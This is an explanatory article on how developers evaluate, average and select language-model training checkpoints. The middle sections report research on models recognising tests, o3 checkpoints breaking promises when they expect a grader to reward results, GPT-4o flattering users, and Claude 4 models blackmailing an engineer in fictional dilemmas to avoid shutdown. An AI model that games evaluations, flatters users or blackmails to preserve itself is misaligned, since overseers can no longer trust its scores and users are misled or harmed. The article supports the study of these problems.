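For the internal measure, the researchers used 16 pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether they described a real user or an evaluator. They averaged the difference in the model's activity between the two versions to get a direction. They then checked whether activity along that direction distinguished real user conversations from questions in MASK, an honesty test.

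The measure separated the two sets even in the pretrained models, did so more clearly after SFT, and stayed at about that level in later stages. The AUC was above 0.7 at the best layer. Choosing the best of many layers inflates that figure somewhat, although random directions separated the two sets less well. The test questions also differ from ordinary conversations in topic and style, so the measure may partly reflect those differences.

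For the written measure, a language model judged 3,000 answers from each checkpoint. The table shows the percentage with any sign of awareness.

| Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 6.1 |

After SFT, the judge rated nearly all of these signs as weak or ambiguous. The two measures were also only weakly correlated on individual questions, with rank correlations below 0.19. A model that never mentions a test may therefore still have recognised it. Heidari and colleagues didn't measure whether recognition changed how honestly the models answered.

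*Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) tested more checkpoints of the 32-billion-weight model, collecting eight answers to each of 444 harmful requests. Stated awareness of being tested appeared in about 1.2% of the reasoning texts at the end of pretraining and was much more common during SFT. It fell sharply after DPO, then rose about 1.5-fold on average between steps 50 and 2,300 of reinforcement learning. Heidari and colleagues found no fall after DPO in this model, perhaps because they used honesty questions instead of harmful requests. Both studies found an increase during reinforcement learning.

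Part of the early rise probably comes from imitation. Among safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and DPO data, 21% of the SFT answers mention the possibility of a test, compared with 8% of the better DPO answers and 1.6% of the worse ones. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that awareness fell during DPO because the better DPO answers mention tests less often than the SFT answers do. A commenter on their post objected that DPO trains on the contrast between the better and worse answers, which should have raised awareness. The objection seems right, so the fall remains unexplained.

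Bharadwaj and Kirk cite earlier work by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that models mentioned a possible test in about 3% to 6% of answers. The models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those answers than in the others. At the upper end of both ranges, this would inflate the overall refusal rate by only about 1.1 points (0.06 × 18). If the rate of such mentions doubled from 3% to 6% between two checkpoints, their comparison would shift by about half a point, which matters only if their scores are close.

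Even that may be too high, because models tend to mention tests on requests they would refuse anyway. Bharadwaj and Kirk controlled for this by comparing answers to the same question. The gap in refusals varied widely between checkpoints and seemed to grow during reinforcement learning. But these figures cover only awareness that models put into words. If models also act on awareness they don't mention, the bias could be much larger.

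More realistic tests are one way to reduce the bias. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary programming tasks in a simulated coding environment. Most of the models they tested couldn't tell these sessions from real ones, and the most accurate, a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, was right only 62% of the time. But when the tasks gave the models a chance to sabotage safety research, they still found the sessions more test-like than real use.

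That snapshot mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by either model. They caution that they might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident it won't get caught.

Testing a model only with reasoning switched on can also hide a change. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers showed no clear shift until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same models became steadily more misaligned as the harmful share grew. Evaluation awareness didn't seem to explain the difference, because the most test-like questions showed no less change than the others. A developer who compares checkpoints only with reasoning on could miss a decline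 that appears when a customer turns reasoning off to save money.

### A late checkpoint whose honesty depends on the grader

Two checkpoints can score the same on an honesty test even if one is following its developers' wishes and the other is giving whatever answer it expects the grader to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated these motives by changing what checkpoints of o3 believed about the grader.

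Two copies of each checkpoint were trained on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set of documents, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two. The documents described these goals but never showed a model acting on them.

The researchers then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by using it. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, in about 300 attempts per condition.

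| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Which checkpoint looks better depends on what both expect the grader to reward. The late checkpoint breaks its promise less often than the earlier one when they expect honesty to be rewarded, but does far worse when they expect results to be rewarded. An honesty test that is easily recognised resembles the first condition, so it could favour the checkpoint whose honesty is more fragile.

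A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also tested four checkpoints with beliefs about harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference as reinforcement learning went on. The results changed much less when the documents were about conflicts between two other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, so the late checkpoints are unlikely to have simply become better at absorbing any document.

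The early checkpoint may not have been honest to begin with. Both sets of documents reduced its promise-breaking well below the original rate, probably because they made honesty more prominent. The evidence also comes from a single reinforcement-learning run without safety training, and the extra training on documents may have changed the models in other ways. Højmark and colleagues' results give reason to doubt honesty scores from late checkpoints, but they don't show that early checkpoints are generally safer to release.

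### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company released the update in April 2025 and started withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

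Before the launch, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy to check this. It launched the model based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

This can be explained without luck or evaluation awareness. None of the tests measured the behaviour that got worse, so a larger sample of the same tests would have supported the same choice. The user trial was also a poor independent check, since the model had been trained on a reward based on similar approval. If training makes a model better at pleasing users, their approval becomes weaker evidence that the model is good for them.

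OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with honesty or personality block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to the judgement of people who talk to the model before release. Their impressions are hard to quantify, but in this case they pointed to a problem that the scores did not show.

### What system cards say about snapshots

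The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's report on how it tested the model, covers several snapshots from different points in training as well as the final release candidate. Some snapshots had received broad safety training, while others were "helpful-only" versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Anthropic tested the snapshots to see how dangerous capabilities developed, not to find the best checkpoint to release. Helpful-only versions are useful for this because refusals can hide what a model is able to do.

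Results from one snapshot may not apply to the next. In its 2024 system card for o1, OpenAI warned that scores for the version in use might differ slightly from those it reported. A model's awareness of being tested can also change before release. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reported that stated awareness rose during training and ended near Claude Sonnet 4.5's level. Souly and colleagues had found a rate less than half of Sonnet 4.5's in a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5, though they used different tests.

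The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) addresses two of these problems. Six days after publication, the company clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training. Tests built that late can't have influenced the training, so they are better evidence of how the model behaves in new situations. The company added that seeing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

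### Training on cases like the test

In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic compared training on test-like cases with training on quite different ones. Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers measured how often a model took the unethical option in three such scenarios, involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

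Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

Training on cases like those in the test improved results on it but didn't reduce misalignment on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models trained on similar dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on such dilemmas. The researchers call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. After such training, passing the test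 is weaker evidence that a model is aligned.

The researchers got better results by writing quite different training conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. This dataset was about a twenty-eighth the size of the larger set of test-like cases, but it improved the test score by as much. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the company's broader alignment assessment. The researchers had tried many versions of their datasets, so the lowest scores on the original test are probably due in part to selection. The broader assessment is better evidence because it covers behaviour unlike the training cases.

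The result supports both sides of the argument about training and selection. Training on cases like those in the test made the test a poor measure of the wider problem, which remained. Training on the principles behind good behaviour seems to have improved the odds that a model behaves well before any selection.

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether such gains fade. They took four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had trained on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. They then trained all four with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness and tested them throughout. Alignment kept improving in all four versions, with no early peak, and the three that had trained on the documents kept their advantage. But the run rewarded harmlessness directly, unlike o3's capabilities training, so it doesn't show that the gains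 would survive a long run that rewards only finished tasks.

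## Averaging checkpoints, and a selection procedure worked through

A developer with several promising checkpoints doesn't have to bet on one of them. They can average the weights, number by number, and get a single model that costs no more to run than any of the originals:

θ_avg = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w_kθ_k

Here θ₁ to θ_k are the weights of the k checkpoints, and the shares w₁ to w_k add up to one.

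### Why averaging can work

Averaging the weights of two networks often doesn't work, because a network's output isn't proportional to its weights. When the two were trained from different random starts, the averaged network usually does no better than guessing.

Suppose a network has one weight, and its loss is the squared distance of that weight from 5. Checkpoints at 3 and 6 have losses of 4 and 1. Their average, 4.5, has a loss of 0.25, because they lie on opposite sides of the best value. Checkpoints at 6 and 7 have losses of 1 and 4, and their average, 6.5, has a loss of 2.25, which is between the two. With a different loss function, 3 and 7 could both be perfect and everything between them bad, and then averaging them would give a bad network.

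Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model usually avoid that last problem. They tend to lie in one region where the loss stays low along the straight line between them. A high learning rate can move a network out of that region.

### Mixing the original model back in

Fine-tuning often improves a classifier on its new task and makes it worse on unfamiliar images. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed a remedy called WiSE-FT, which mixes the original weights θ₀ with the fine-tuned weights θ₁:

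θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that can classify photos by matching them with captions, on the ImageNet photo collection. They then tested it on ImageNet and five related collections, which included sketches and paintings. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Weights | ImageNet | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Original (α = 0) | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuned (α = 1) | 86.2 | 68.6 |
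| Even mixture (α = 0.5) | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| Best α for each column | 87.1 | 77.4 |

The even mixture scored higher on both measures than either of the models it combines. The researchers also varied the learning rate and the number of epochs, but no setting did as well as mixing, so stopping early would not have matched it either. They chose the α in the last row using the test images, which makes those scores slightly too high. Those scores are still at most half a point above the even mixture's, so a developer loses little by fixing α at 0.5 in advance.

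In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) trained small models on maths with SFT for ten epochs. Accuracy with one attempt kept rising, while pass@k for larger k peaked early. Stopping early would therefore have preserved pass@k but given up some single-attempt accuracy. An equal average of the weights from the first and last epochs largely avoided this tradeoff. When a vote or a reward model picked from many answers to each MATH-500 problem, the averaged model did 5% to 7% better than the last checkpoint. It was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning than an early or late checkpoint.

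A mixture can also lose the behaviour that fine-tuning was meant to add. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) mixed the pretrained version of Gemma-3-12B with its released chat version. ToxiGen tests how a model handles toxic language, and higher scores mean safer behaviour.

| Share of the chat model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | ToxiGen |
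|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 0.024 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.265 | 47.5 | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| 1 | 39.8 | 0.533 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

The even mixture is better than the chat model on MMLU-Pro in both accuracy and calibration, but it follows instructions far less reliably, and its safety score is no better than the pretrained model's. Mixing in even 10% of the pretrained model lowered the ToxiGen score by 28 points. Hu and colleagues warn that anyone who uses such a mixture must test its safety thoroughly. A developer who only wants better calibration can first try rescaling the chat model's confidence, which doesn't change its answers.

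*CapTrack* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a Llama model fine-tuned on legal material. Mixing the original model back in preserved more of its general abilities but lost some of the legal gains, and none of the merging methods tested avoided this. *Thomson* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. The team's early models, which had extra pretraining on new material and a fresh round of post-training, were no better on the new domain or on general abilities than one that had skipped the extra pretraining. Strengthening the extra pretraining and mixing some of the earlier model back in produced a model that was better on both.

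That team searched over four learning rates, four amounts of data and mixing ratios from 1:9 to 10:0. Trying every whole-number ratio with every learning rate and amount of data would give 160 candidates. Each extra value of α adds a candidate that can win by luck, so choosing the mixture needs the same precautions as choosing a checkpoint.

### Averaging along one run

Averaging neighbouring checkpoints has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate. Suppose a run saves four checkpoints, and u₂, u₃ and u₄ are the changes in the weights from each one to the next. The plain average of the four is

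θ₁ + ¾u₂ + ½u₃ + ¼u₄

The later a change comes, the more the average shrinks it, as a falling learning rate would. The match is approximate, because a lower learning rate would also have altered the changes themselves. *WSM* (2025) uses this similarity to convert learning-rate schedules into sets of shares for the checkpoints in the average. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) also uses it, to predict from an average taken while the learning rate is still high how good the model will be after the rate comes down.

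Averaging should therefore help most when the learning rate is high. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports gains of 2 to 4 points from averaging during the constant-rate phase of pretraining, but the advantage had largely disappeared by the end of the run. The released base model was still an average. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes a base model released as an average. It combined the last six checkpoints, spaced 25 steps apart, and was stronger than any of them. In the short SFT runs that Chang and colleagues studied, the learning rate had already fallen, so averaging the last few checkpoints would probably change little.

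*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) compares 22 merged models with the checkpoint the developers had already selected for Soofi S, a German and English model with about 30 billion weights. The best merge raised German accuracy from 80.10% to 80.34% and lowered English accuracy from 77.39% to 77.28%. Its average rank over four measures was much better, 3.00 against 9.25, but ranks ignore the size of a difference, and these differences were tiny. The developers kept their selected checkpoint because no merge was clearly better.

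### Model soups, and merges that fail

Developers can also average models from separate fine-tuning runs. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model on ImageNet 72 times with different settings. A uniform soup averages all 72 models. To make a greedy soup, they started with the model that scored best on held-out images, then tried adding the others from best to worst, keeping each one only if held-out accuracy didn't fall.

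The greedy soup kept five models. It scored 81.0% on ImageNet and 50.8% on the other image collections, compared with 80.4% and 47.8% for the best single model. The uniform soup scored slightly lower than the best single model on ImageNet (80.0%) but had the highest score of the three on the other collections (51.5%). The second-best single model was only half a point behind the best on ImageNet but four points behind on the other collections, which shows the risk of choosing just one. Soups don't improve calibration the way that averaging several models' outputs does.

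All 72 models had learned the same task. Merging models trained on different tasks often fails badly. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) merged groups of eight models, each fine-tuned for a different task. In two thirds of the 25 groups, performance on at least one task fell by more than 30%, and only one group kept the drop within 10% on every task. With Qwen2.5-7B, plain averaging reduced accuracy at spotting duplicate questions from 88.0% to 63.2%. The choice of tasks affected performance much more than the merging method did.

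Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested six ways of merging 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four language models, chosen without regard to whether they were compatible. Only the simplest method, which adds up each version's changes to the base model, reliably gave an improvement, generally of less than 1%. The effect of merging also seems to depend on how the models were trained. In *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026), plain averaging lowered the performance of models trained by SFT by 22% and that of models trained by reinforcement learning by 17%.

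Simple averaging can work better than more elaborate methods when the checkpoints come from a single run. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) found that it beat one such method, TIES, when both drew on the same 25 checkpoints from one run. TIES discards small changes to the weights and changes that conflict between models, which makes sense when the models learned different tasks. But successive checkpoints from one run differ by many small changes in a consistent direction, so discarding small changes loses some of what the model has learned.

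### A procedure for several goals

A developer can therefore add an averaged checkpoint to the candidates, but still has to choose one, usually with several behaviours in mind. The following procedure combines the precautions from the earlier evidence.

1. Before training, choose a main score and set a minimum level for every other behaviour that matters.
2. List the candidate checkpoints, including any averages and their shares, and write down the rule for choosing among them.
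3. Split the evaluation items at random into a selection set and a reporting set.
4. Test the candidates on the selection set and exclude any that miss a minimum.
5. Keep the final checkpoint unless another beats its main score by a stated margin. If the final checkpoint missed a minimum, the latest one that passed becomes the default.
6. Measure the chosen checkpoint once on the reporting set and publish that result.
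7. Move the used reporting items into the selection set or retire them, and collect new ones for the next run.

The margin in step 5 serves the same purpose as the one-standard-error rule. Preferring the latest checkpoint makes sense when the main score tends to rise during training, because the choice then depends less on noisy scores.

Tian, Tang and Wu (2026), in *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit*, split their data this way. They trained a model to write code that reproduces a picture, chose a checkpoint using 150 examples and kept 945 others for the final evaluation. At a success rate of 90%, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points with 150 examples and 1.0 with 945, so the final evaluation is fairly precise but the choice of checkpoint is noisy.

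A random split doesn't help if the training data contains the test questions. Soofi S was trained on paraphrased questions from GPQA because GPQA's only published file is labelled "train" and the team's software treated it as training data. The score on GPQA-Diamond rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4, in line with other tests, so the checkpoint curves didn't look suspicious. Outsiders found the problem by reading the dataset. Developers need to compare the evaluation items with the training data directly.

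### Eight invented checkpoints

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer fine-tunes an assistant for 8,000 steps and saves a checkpoint every 1,000. The main score is task accuracy. The model must also answer at least 80% of the honesty questions truthfully, refuse at least 95% of harmful requests and have a calibration error of at most 10 points. The developer measures calibration after using separate examples to rescale each checkpoint's confidence, so that an error rescaling can fix doesn't rule out a good model.

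The selection set has 1,000 task questions, 500 honesty questions and 500 harmful requests. If two checkpoints get different marks on 100 of the task questions, the standard error of the difference is √100/1,000, or 1 point, so the developer sets the margin at 2 points. The table gives each score with its standard error. For calibration, the average in the last column uses 100 minus the calibration error.

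| Step | Task accuracy | Honesty | Calibration error | Refusals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55.2 ± 1.6 | 77.4 ± 1.9 | 12.1 ± 1.4 | 98.2 ± 0.6 | 79.7 |
| 2,000 | 63.1 ± 1.5 | 82.6 ± 1.7 | 9.6 ± 1.3 | 98.0 ± 0.6 | 83.5 |
| 3,000 | 69.0 ± 1.5 | 86.2 ± 1.5 | 7.9 ± 1.2 | 97.6 ± 0.7 | 86.2 |
| 4,000 | 74.3 ± 1.4 | 87.4 ± 1.5 | 6.8 ± 1.2 | 97.0 ± 0.8 | 88.0 |
| 5,000 | 73.8 ± 1.4 | 86.8 ± 1.5 | 6.5 ± 1.2 | 96.4 ± 0.8 | 87.6 |
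| 6,000 | 78.1 ± 1.3 | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 6.0 ± 1.1 | 92.8 ± 1.2 | 88.6 |
| 7,000 | 79.0 ± 1.3 | 84.0 ± 1.6 | 7.1 ± 1.1 | 90.2 ± 1.3 | 86.5 |
| 8,000 | 79.6 ± 1.3 | 78.8 ± 1.8 | 8.8 ± 1.1 | 87.4 ± 1.5 | 84.3 |

Step 6,000 has the highest average. Compared with step 5,000, it scores 4.3 points higher on accuracy, 2.8 higher on honesty and 0.5 higher on calibration, but 3.6 lower on refusals. Because a point on each measure counts equally, the average rises by 1. But this checkpoint complied with 36 of the 500 harmful requests, which is over the developer's limit of 25.

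The procedure excludes steps 6,000 to 8,000 because of their refusals, and step 1,000 because of its honesty and calibration. Step 5,000 is the latest remaining checkpoint. Step 4,000 is half a point more accurate, which is less than the margin, so the developer keeps step 5,000.

Now suppose that each of the two choosers measures their checkpoint on a reporting set of the same size.

| Measure | Minimum | Step 5,000 (procedure) | Step 6,000 (highest average) |
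|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | – | 75.1 ± 1.4 | 76.9 ± 1.3 |
| Honesty | 80 | 86.0 ± 1.6 | 86.4 ± 1.5 |
| Calibration error | 10 at most | 6.9 ± 1.2 | 6.7 ± 1.1 |
| Refusals | 95 | 95.8 ± 0.9 | 91.4 ± 1.3 |
| Average | – | 87.5 | 87.0 |

The average for step 6,000 falls from 88.6 to 87.0, mostly because its honesty score, which was partly luck the first time, drops by 3.2 points. The average for step 5,000 hardly changes, since the procedure didn't choose it for having the highest scores. But a checkpoint can also pass a minimum partly by luck, and step 5,000's refusals are slightly lower the second time.

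The reporting set also leaves some doubt about the better choice, because with refusals at 95.8 ± 0.9%, the true rate could easily be below 95%. If a model's true refusal rate on harmful requests is 96%, a developer needs about 2,700 requests to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is above 95% with a one-sided test at the 5% level. If step 5,000 had missed the minimum on the reporting set, the developer would have needed new items to report on step 4,000 instead.

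### What the procedure costs

Each checkpoint gives 2,000 answers on the selection set, so testing all eight takes 16,000, and the reporting set adds 2,000. Measuring only the final checkpoint would take 2,000. The developer can reduce the selection total by running the tests in order. Testing refusals first takes 4,000 answers and removes three checkpoints. Testing honesty on the other five takes 2,500 and removes one more. Only four then need the 1,000 task questions, so selection takes 10,500 answers.

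Good test items may be harder to get than computing time. The first run needs 4,000 items, and each later run needs about 2,000 new ones for reporting. Somebody has to write the honesty questions and harmful requests and check that they measure what they should.

Every additional minimum also makes it more likely that a good checkpoint will be excluded by chance. A checkpoint whose true level is one standard error above a minimum has a 16% chance of scoring below it. With three such minimums and independent errors, the chance of missing at least one is 40%, and with five it is 58%. A developer could instead exclude a checkpoint only if it scores more than one standard error below a minimum. That cuts the 16% to about 2%, but a checkpoint whose true level is one standard error too low then passes half the time instead of 16% of the time. Adding test items reduces both kinds of mistake. If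 that isn't possible, it is better to keep minimums for the few behaviours where a shortfall would stop a release.

### When to change the training instead

In the invented run, step 5,000 scored 5.8 points lower on the task than the final checkpoint. Refusals begin to fall while accuracy is still rising, so no checkpoint has both the highest accuracy and the highest refusal rate. Testing more checkpoints between steps 5,000 and 6,000 might recover a point or two. Adding some refusal examples to the training data could recover more, since a small number were enough to restore refusals in the experiments by Guo and colleagues.

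Changing the training is usually better when no checkpoint passes, when those that pass lose more of the main score than the developer can accept, or when the decline has a known cause and remedy. A more accurate judge kept the medical score rising in the rubric experiments, Rubric Dropout reduced the late decline, and enough extra images nearly removed robust overfitting. In each case, stopping early would have avoided the decline but given up any gains that further training could have added.

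Selecting an earlier checkpoint makes more sense when another run is expensive and the loss is small, especially if several neighbouring checkpoints pass. If only one passes, and by a narrow margin, repeating the run may not produce an acceptable checkpoint. The developer may be able to try a remedy without repeating the whole run, by continuing from a saved checkpoint with the new data mixed in. They can then test the result against every minimum, because fixing one behaviour can damage another.
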